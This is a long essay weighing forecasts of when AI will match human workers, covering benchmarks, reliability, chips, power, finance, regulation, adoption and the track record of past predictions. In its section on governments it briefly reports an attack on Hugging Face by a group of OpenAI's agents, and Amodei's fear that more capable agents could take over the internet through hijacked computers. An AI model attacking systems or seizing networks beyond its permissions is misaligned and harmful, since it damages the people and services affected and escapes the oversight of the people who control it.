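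*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent compares an old chip design with a newer version, diagnoses a fault, adapts the newer version's repairs, seeks security approval and writes a notice for customers. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with one retry after feedback.

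Those scores understate the quality of the agent's work, because failing one assignment means failing all the later ones in the same task, and a single fault among about 27 requirements is enough to fail. The agent passed 76% of the assignments it attempted. The test also has no comparison with an agent that forgets everything between tasks, so it can't show how much the experience helped. It also left out the strongest models of late 2026.

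None of these tests lasts close to six months. They show that text can support real learning over a few games or assignments, but not that an agent could develop an experienced editor's judgement. In his 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. That December, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he predicted early versions of this ability in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years later. His more recent forecast of superintelligence by 2030 suggests he now expects human-level learning sooner. Amodei saw a "good chance" of solving the problem by early 2028, though he thinks powerful AI may not need to learn on the job.

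### Few examples, world models and original insight

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis listed gaps besides continual learning, namely learning from a few examples, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

Models are worse than people at learning from few examples, as the size of their training data shows. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about seven billion words. Models train on trillions of tokens, and one trillion is more than 100 such lifetimes of reading. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

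Amodei accepts that this is a real puzzle but doubts that it matters. Evolution has already shaped people's brains before they start learning, so he places a model's training somewhere between evolution and a human education. Once trained, a model can learn a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions. The results of the hidden-rule games support him, since the best models worked out unfamiliar rules in about as many attempts as people did. However, the games gave clear feedback and allowed repeated attempts, while a company facing its first serious lawsuit gets only one.

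LeCun says models lack a "world model", an internal picture of cause and effect that lets a person predict what an action will do before taking it. At Davos he said he couldn't imagine building agents without one. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to train world models on video. Agents have since completed software tasks that take people a week, so either they can predict consequences well enough in code or they don't need to. They do worse outside software. The Stockholm café's order of 120 eggs, with no stove to cook them on, is the kind of mistake LeCun's theory predicts. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an agent worked out which hotel rooms were safe for which guests, but then filled them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep.

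It is harder to tell whether AI models lack original insight. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked. It had advantages over human mathematicians, most of whom believed the conjecture and so weren't trying to refute it. Few of them knew the necessary technique from another branch of mathematics, and the proof was very laborious. Wiblin saw no flash of insight in the model's work, though he noted that people also solve most problems by applying familiar tools.

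Much bigger results followed, including the Navier–Stokes solution in September and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Either the models have some insight or mathematics requires less of it than many people thought, so a supposed lack of insight is no longer a good reason to expect AI to stall in mathematics. But Hassabis had set a different test in January, whether AI could come up with important conjectures of its own. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so solving them doesn't meet that test.

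Even if Hassabis is right about the missing breakthroughs, AGI could still be close. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the need for a new method doesn't by itself make AGI distant. It lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models, the latest three from 2017, 2022 and 2024. If discoveries keep coming two to five years apart, one or two more would take between 2 and 10 years. This estimate is rough because people choose such lists in hindsight and a lab may already have the next idea.

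### Reliability

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent has a probability *p* of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. This gives the earlier figures for 100 steps: 37% for an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and 90% for one that does so 99.9% of the time. At 1,000 steps, the second agent's chance also falls to 37%, so cutting the error rate per step to a tenth only allows tasks ten times as long for the same chance of success.

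The argument weakens if the agent can correct itself. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Self-correction works well in programming, where tests expose many faults and the agent can restore an earlier version. It works less well when a mistake can't be undone, such as an email sent to the wrong client, or when the mistake looks right to the agent every time it checks.

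*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes on easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When credit required answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

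GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter test, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If its errors were random, its stricter score would have been only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). The score was higher because the model nearly always failed on the same few questions and was dependable on the rest. The simple formula therefore exaggerates the danger for a model like this, but trying again won't help with the questions it consistently gets wrong.

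About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More time to reason hardly helped with these errors. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the strict test from 55% to 98% for mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people overall. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, and people working without tools answered only 91% correctly on a single try. Nobody tested whether people would be consistent over 16 answers. But models and people tend to make different mistakes. People did best on the visual questions, where models did worst, so an employer can't assume that an agent capable of hard analysis will also read a simple diagram correctly. This weakness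 may not last long. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the strict test, compared with 50% for Fable 5.1, which came out about two months earlier.

### Physical work

The widest version of the claim, which includes physical work such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, has the least evidence. The main tests behind the forecasts, such as METR's tasks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, don't involve robots. The AI agent that ran the café in Stockholm hired people to make the coffee.

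LeCun's main example of what current AI lacks is physical work. In January 2026 he pointed out that models could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots and no "level-five" self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in parts of some cities, but they don't meet that demanding standard. A household robot has to cope with even more variety, because every kitchen is different.

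Robots are also harder to train than chatbots. The internet holds a vast amount of text but few records of how firmly to grip a wet glass. A real robot can't practise millions of times overnight, and a simulated one may learn habits that fail with real cloth or water. Physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are harder to undo, so self-correction is less useful to a robot than to a coding agent. The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam are another bad sign, since 16% of the failures involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, as things in a kitchen drawer usually are. But this is only indirect evidence, because robots have other sensors and can move to get a better view.

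AI systems that do research better than any human might solve these problems quickly by designing better training methods and simulators. But someone would still have to build the robots and test them in real homes and hospitals. In Cotra's median forecasts from the spring, AI matches people at AI research about two and a half years before it can also do the physical work of making and running AI. Amodei's dated forecast left out robotics, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

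### Why agents improved anyway

In autumn 2025, many people in the industry thought AI wouldn't do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, learned continually or had a fundamentally new design. Claude Opus 4.5 changed many minds within about two months. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning or world models that could explain its success, which he attributes to more computing power, more data and reinforcement learning.

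Agents also learned to use ordinary computer programs sooner than Patel expected. In June 2025, he doubted a forecast by two Anthropic researchers that agents would use computers reliably by the end of 2026. He argued that there was little data to train them on, and that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. By December 2026, the best models scored 98% on routine tasks in office software. Patel's own test was harder, however. He wanted an agent to do his company's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices, and gave even odds that one could by 2028.

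These cases are a good reason not to treat every missing ability as a barrier. But the gains of late 2025 were largest in programming, where the missing abilities matter least because the code serves as a memory and tests catch many of the errors. Those gains don't show that agents can manage without the same abilities in jobs that have neither a similar record nor tests.

Patel's video editors have such a job, and he and Amodei have both predicted when AI will be able to do it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would understand his channel as well as a person would after six months. When he asked Amodei about the same job in February 2026, Amodei guessed one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029, and called it "more like a 50/50 thing".

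## Could chips, power, money, governments or slow adoption hold things up?

Even if today's models aren't missing any crucial ability, the labs need chips, electricity and money to train better ones, and governments could stop them. Only a binding political limit seems likely to delay the capability by much before January 2028, when the period Amodei gave at Davos ends. A shortage of chips or money would matter more from about 2029. Slow adoption would mainly delay the effects on jobs and the economy.

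### Chips

The leading labs' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. That was about four times as much as a year earlier, while the world's total tripled.

OpenAI and Anthropic could expand faster than the world's total supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, the two companies together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped labs combined probably had less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or systems such as those that choose what people see on social media.

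In Epoch AI's example, two labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. But the total may be growing more slowly than that. Newer Epoch AI figures show that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years, or around 2029.

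After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes 18 months instead of 12.

Production may not keep growing even that fast. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips is rising by only 20% a year. AI has grown much faster than that partly by taking production away from phones, games and other uses, but it has more room to do this with some components than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, but more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging that joins memory to the dies. Memory and packaging were therefore the main bottlenecks that year.

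Suppose memory and packaging catch up and only the dies are scarce. If each year's dies are 30% better than the last, AI needs about 90% more of them each year for its computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. With total supply rising by 20% a year, AI would be using every advanced die by about 2030. After that, its computing capacity would grow by only 56% a year, from 20% more dies that are each 30% better, and a fourfold increase would take about three years.

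This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with Wiblin's expectation that progress will slow after about 2030 if AI hasn't automated AI research by then. Forecasters who expect powerful AI in 2027 or 2028 can largely ignore the problem, but those who expect it in 2031 and assume that computing power will keep growing fourfold a year until then should push their date back by up to two years. The delay could be shorter because labs also improve their algorithms, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

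Rental prices show that chips are already scarce. Over the past decade, a given amount of computing power became about 30% cheaper to buy each year. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an H100 rose by 50%, even though much better chips were on sale.

A leading lab can still get more chips by outbidding its rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The lab leaders' claim would come true if just one lab succeeded, so moving chips from a weaker lab to a stronger one could make that happen sooner, even if the total number of chips grows slowly.

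### Power

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch AI takes to mean perhaps 12. To reach that, capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. If a third of the 12 gigawatts weren't ready in time, OpenAI would be about five months behind its plan.

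So far, builders have found the power for ever larger sites. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing power has doubled faster, every seven months, also according to Epoch AI. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year, so the electricity supply can grow more slowly than computing power without holding it back.

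Construction time may be a bigger problem than electricity. In the past, a lab could rent the few chips it needed for a new model. Later it had to order tens of thousands, and the next increases require new data centres and chip factories. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these longer waits would slow the growth of computing power. But they also make the near future easier to predict, because the labs will probably train most of their 2027 models on equipment they have already ordered. Before January 2028, late chips or grid connections are more likely to delay the labs by months than by years.

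### Money

Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's growth as of July had continued, its revenue would have equalled the world's current GDP in early 2028. Growth has since slowed. A securities filing of 2 November shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year.

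Anthropic sells its models for more than they cost to run. By May 2026, running them took less than 30 cents of each dollar of sales, down from 62 cents a year earlier. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so the chip shortage is already costing it money.

The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in that much revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would need about two years, and at 20%, a little over three. Anthropic can probably afford its plans if growth stays very fast, but would have to raise a great deal of money or renegotiate its commitments if growth stopped.

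The whole industry faces the same problem. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the labs have absorbed most of the existing supply, quadrupling computing power every year would require that spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

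Much of the money is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and in late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. If the AI company gets into trouble, the chip maker loses an investment and a customer.

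A funding squeeze would slow the growth of the labs' computing power, but they could still train new models on the chips they already have. If a lab went bankrupt, a stronger rival could take over its equipment. If the squeeze cut growth from fourfold to twofold a year for two years, the labs would end up with four times their original computing power instead of 16 times, which would put them one year behind. A squeeze in early 2027 would therefore have little effect on AI's capabilities by January 2028, but could delay progress expected in 2029 or 2030 by a year or more.

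#### Could agents cost more than people?

Money would be a different kind of obstacle if agents could match people only by costing more to run. Wiblin feared this in January 2026, because he thought more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question. If that trend continued, an agent would eventually cost more than the person it replaced.

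He changed his mind after Redwood Research studied METR's tasks. Models write hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning per task than they did several years ago, but mainly because the tasks are bigger, and bigger tasks also take people longer. The cost of getting an AI to complete a task successfully has stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, or $60 for work that takes $2,000 of an engineer's time. The costs in *TasteVal* give almost the same ratio for AI research.

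Labs could pay for an agent to think roughly 30 times as long on each task and still spend no more than they would on a person. Wiblin expects only a one-off gain from this, because each extra bit of thinking helps less. A 50% increase in chip rents would make little difference, since it would raise an agent's cost from 3% to at most 4.5% of a person's.

But the 3% figure comes from one analysis of well-specified tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's maximum budget was three quarters of the median freelancer's price. So for now, agents may be cheap only for work they already do well.

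### Governments and deliberate slowing

By autumn 2026, the people who had promised powerful AI soon were also asking for limits on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the labs must slow down because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He attributed the faster progress mainly to AI helping to build the next generation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

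His plan has three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators such as METR the same sort of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the labs keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stand in the way.
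3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Adding one to two years to his June forecast would put powerful AI between June 2028 and June 2030.

In November he proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

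On 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin reports that labs would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A week later Altman went further and asked for "common limits" on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. He regretted this conclusion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. But Sanders reports that he doesn't think a limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

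The proposed limit on how far AI may surpass people would have no effect until AI has surpassed them, so it wouldn't stop Amodei's prediction from coming true. The proposed speed limit on self-improvement could stop it, because the shortest forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research.

#### What limits already exist?

No current law or agreement appears to limit how fast a US lab may improve its models. The closest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies are to have "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei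 described it as "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

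Congress would have to move unusually quickly to delay AI development before January 2028. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that talks very slowly. A voluntary agreement among the labs could take effect much sooner, but each lab would fall behind if its rivals cheated, and some forms of coordination would be illegal without government support.

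#### If politics makes a forecast miss

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a prediction of what will actually happen also has to include the chance of political intervention. In an invented example, powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if governments impose a strict limit. If the chance of such a limit is 20%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

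A missed date could therefore have a political cause, and wouldn't by itself show that the forecaster had misjudged the technology. But politics could also become an easy excuse. Anyone who blames it should be able to name a limit that took effect before the deadline and show that it made a lab postpone work it was otherwise ready to do. Calls for a slowdown don't meet that test, and neither does a one-page accord that doesn't limit the pace of development. The evaluators inside Anthropic could help establish whether a limit delayed work there.

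As reported, Amodei's Davos forecast made no exception for a slowdown. If Anthropic slows its own work, he could fairly say that circumstances had changed, but he would still have been wrong about the date.

### Adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But a hospital that buys a better model still has to test it, train staff, protect patients' data and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and releasing a new model every two months doesn't speed up that work.

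Amodei largely agrees that intelligence is not enough. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he pointed out that cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time however clever the experimenter is. Some fields also lack data, and laws and habits limit what anyone can do with a good idea. Sanders gives the example of rentosertib, a lung-disease drug that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. The first patient in a new trial received it in September 2026. The company expects the trial to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, a period that a better model can't shorten.

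Amodei's forecasts for AI's effects are slower than his forecast for its capability because a lab has to build a capable system only once, while thousands of employers must each decide what to do with it, and every new drug needs its own trials. He gave one to five years for the disruption of entry-level office jobs and, in September, 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases.

Adoption could still be faster than Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect. Altman has pointed to new companies in which two or three founders direct a huge number of agents. These companies have no old departments to reorganise, so an established firm might lose customers to them before it finishes its own trials. Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth in a year also shows that many businesses are willing to buy AI quickly, although buying it is easier than reorganising a company to use it.

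Slow adoption could also delay the development of more capable agents. The labs' plans to add computing power depend on revenue from customers, so disappointing sales in 2027 could mean fewer chips in 2029. And if few accountants or site managers use agents at work, the labs will collect less of the data they may need to train AI for those jobs.

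## How have earlier predictions turned out?

Every well-known forecast of human-level AI whose deadline has passed was wrong. Forecasts of narrower things, such as test scores, have been much more accurate, and lately they have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. The labs' own forecasts have a mixed record.

| Who and when | Words | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
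| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines capable "of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970, in *Life*, magazine | A machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | December 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | December 2025 | Right for programming, wrong for most other work |
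| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, months late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Wrong for the industry, fairly close at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due, but behind schedule |
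| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by a lenient definition |
| Altman, autumn 2025 | Agents will go from "multi-hour tasks to multi-day tasks" | December 2026 | Right |

### Sixty years of missed dates

Simon and Minsky were among the founders of AI research. Simon's forecast was the broadest of the four claims and included physical work. By 1985, his deadline, computers could play chess well but could not clean a room. Minsky later said that *Life* had misquoted him.

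For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years after they were made. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were much like non-experts', a result AI Impacts later traced to a spreadsheet error.

This long run of failures is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than it looks. Predictions of an earlier date would have failed even if today's forecasts are right. Simon and Minsky also had no measurements like METR's to extrapolate. Still, their mistakes are a good reason not to accept a forecast just because a leading researcher made it.

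### Amodei and 90% of the code

Amodei made both coding forecasts on 10 March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), while answering a question about jobs. He didn't specify whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

If he meant the whole software industry, he was far off. In DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*, developers at 266 companies estimated that AI wrote 22% of their code in the last quarter of 2025, just after the deadline. The estimated share rose to 27.4% in the next quarter and 51.9% in the one after that, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). The early estimates may be low, because researchers who trained a model to recognise AI-written code on GitHub found that the US share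 was already nearly 30% in late 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Even Google reported only 50% in late 2025, and later 75%, according to TechSpot.

Amodei's forecast looks better if he meant only Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, or added to its shared codebase, in October 2025. That month, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, "not uniformly".

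In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that AI wrote 70 to 90% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). By May AI's share of merged code was above 80%, and Anthropic notes that its leaders had estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. Amodei had said that reaching 90% would take three to six months. Greenblatt had predicted that Anthropic would get there between 9 and 15 months after Amodei spoke, or by June 2026, which looks about right.

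Greenblatt reads the forecast as a 65% chance of success within six months. A 65% forecast that turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

The share of code written by AI was also a poor measure of what AI adds. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* studied data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. DX found that the typical batch of changes grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year, so AI's share of the lines can rise faster than its share of the work.

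### Agents, superhuman AI and the research intern

Altman's forecast about the workforce came true first for programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that by September 2025, Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million, while agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. Outside programming, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index that October. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, so even a year without any would not have proved him wrong.

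Musk's forecast was bolder and failed more clearly. At the end of 2025, the best model correctly answered 37.2% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Experts could answer the questions in their own field, but no one person could answer them all, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model was smarter than a person. The freelance projects are better evidence, because ordinary professionals had completed all of them. Musk has since moved his date to the end of 2026.

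OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had created an automated research intern on time. Altman had called the goal "plausible" rather than likely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and doesn't limit how much help the system may have, and in practice the system often needed help.

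Human interns need help too, and METR's tests also suggest that OpenAI's best model can do some multi-day tasks. OpenAI's claim is probably true, but the company chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. OpenAI will find it harder to use a lenient definition to meet its March 2028 goal of a true automated researcher.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In November 2025, Greenblatt set out for Redwood Research how to tell whether Anthropic's forecast had come true. On his reading, powerful AI would be able to do three things:

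- advance AI with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would
- do virtually all the remote research and development work of any one company, in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

AI wouldn't have to do all this work everywhere at once, since there might not be enough chips. Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, because he thought "early 2027" most naturally meant the first four months of the year.

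Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He thought it would probably take a breakthrough that put progress far above its trend, and such breakthroughs seemed to happen about once a decade. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. On that assumption, Anthropic's Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.25 whether or not the forecast comes true, while Greenblatt's will be 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it succeeds.

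Amodei himself may have been less sure than that. Four days after Anthropic published its submission, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models would match Nobel Prize winners and do any remote work in another two, three or "maybe four years", and put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". That period runs from March 2027 to March 2029. Someone who gives the whole period a 75% chance can't easily give its first few months a 50% chance. If the prediction hasn't come true by July 2027, that would be stronger evidence against the company's blog post than against what Amodei said in that talk.

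### How far along the path is AI?

Anthropic published no milestones for checking whether AI was on track to meet its prediction, so Greenblatt made some. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI reaches a similar level in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. He therefore had to fit the scenario's remaining 27 months into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened each step to about 60% of its original length.

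| Due | Milestone | Evidence by early December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, AI usually completes a day's work, and people write very little code by hand | AI wrote 70 to 90% of Anthropic's code by January. METR's best time horizon was about 12 hours | Mostly met, speedup unclear |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two weeks' work | METR's best horizon was at least 16 hours in May | Missed on task length, speedup unclear |
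| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes many months' work | OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with help | Missed |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge new programs that are easy to check | Claude had written a C compiler almost alone by April | Partly met, months early |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | METR found in October that AI was still mainly assisting people | No sign of it |
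| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | | Not due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | | Not due |

The milestones for task length refer to a lab's own engineering work, which is messier than METR's tests, so Greenblatt's rule of thumb was to halve METR's figure. The 40-hour horizon of November 2026 then becomes 20 hours. His path had AI at 8 hours in March and 80 hours in June, so it would have passed 20 hours in about late April. By this measure, AI was about seven months behind the path and had progressed at half the required speed.

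AI could have stayed on this path only if progress had suddenly accelerated, because going from 8 hours to 80 in three months means doubling every 27 days. Greenblatt said in the comments on his post that he expected a doubling about every five and a half months, according to Redwood Research. The actual doubling time in 2026 was about four months.

Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether engineers' speed has reached the predicted milestones. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which would put the company ahead of the predicted path. Kokotajlo's August estimate of a factor of two would put it well behind. The labs also have unreleased models, so one of them could have automated its research engineering this month without telling anyone, although METR's October findings make that unlikely.

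Building large programs is the one area where AI moved faster than the predicted path. In tests that Greenblatt described for Redwood Research in April, AI wrote a program that came close to beating a large commercial one in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. He had placed such projects late on the path because he thought AI would need to be close to automating all engineering before it could do them. AI could do them much earlier, which suggests that they are a poor sign of how close it is to automating all engineering.

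Greenblatt had also said in advance that if AI stayed on the path until June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only about 15%. AI didn't stay on the path, but METR's November report on Anthropic's pace suggests faster progress, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. The path allowed just one month between the automation of AI research and powerful AI. At that speed, a lab could automate its research as late as the start of June and still meet the July deadline, but few forecasters expect powerful AI to follow so quickly.

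In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That error is small over a decade but large enough to make a two-year forecast wrong.

### The doubters' record

Karpathy, the OpenAI founding member who doubted agents, had to change his mind fastest. In October 2025 he said that agents lacked abilities such as continual learning and that fixing all their problems would take about a decade. He had just found coding agents unhelpful on a project of his own. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He later said that he had left about 20% of his coding to agents in November and about 80% in December.

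His ten-year forecast runs until 2035, and agents still have some of the problems he listed. But he underestimated how useful agents could be before anyone fixed those problems. He still expects AGI in about ten years, according to a 2026 scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the labs, made a more exact prediction. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are about understanding or writing text and film: following a new film, following a new novel, writing a biography with no invented facts and writing a legal brief with no invented cases. The others are:

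- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check
- writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

AI has come closest on proofs. OpenAI put its proof of the local smoothing conjecture into computer-checkable code within a day, but most of its October manuscripts came without such code. The year's mathematical results are also the best candidates for a great discovery. The judges could reasonably accept or reject them, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and Marcus asked for a discovery that changes how scientists think.

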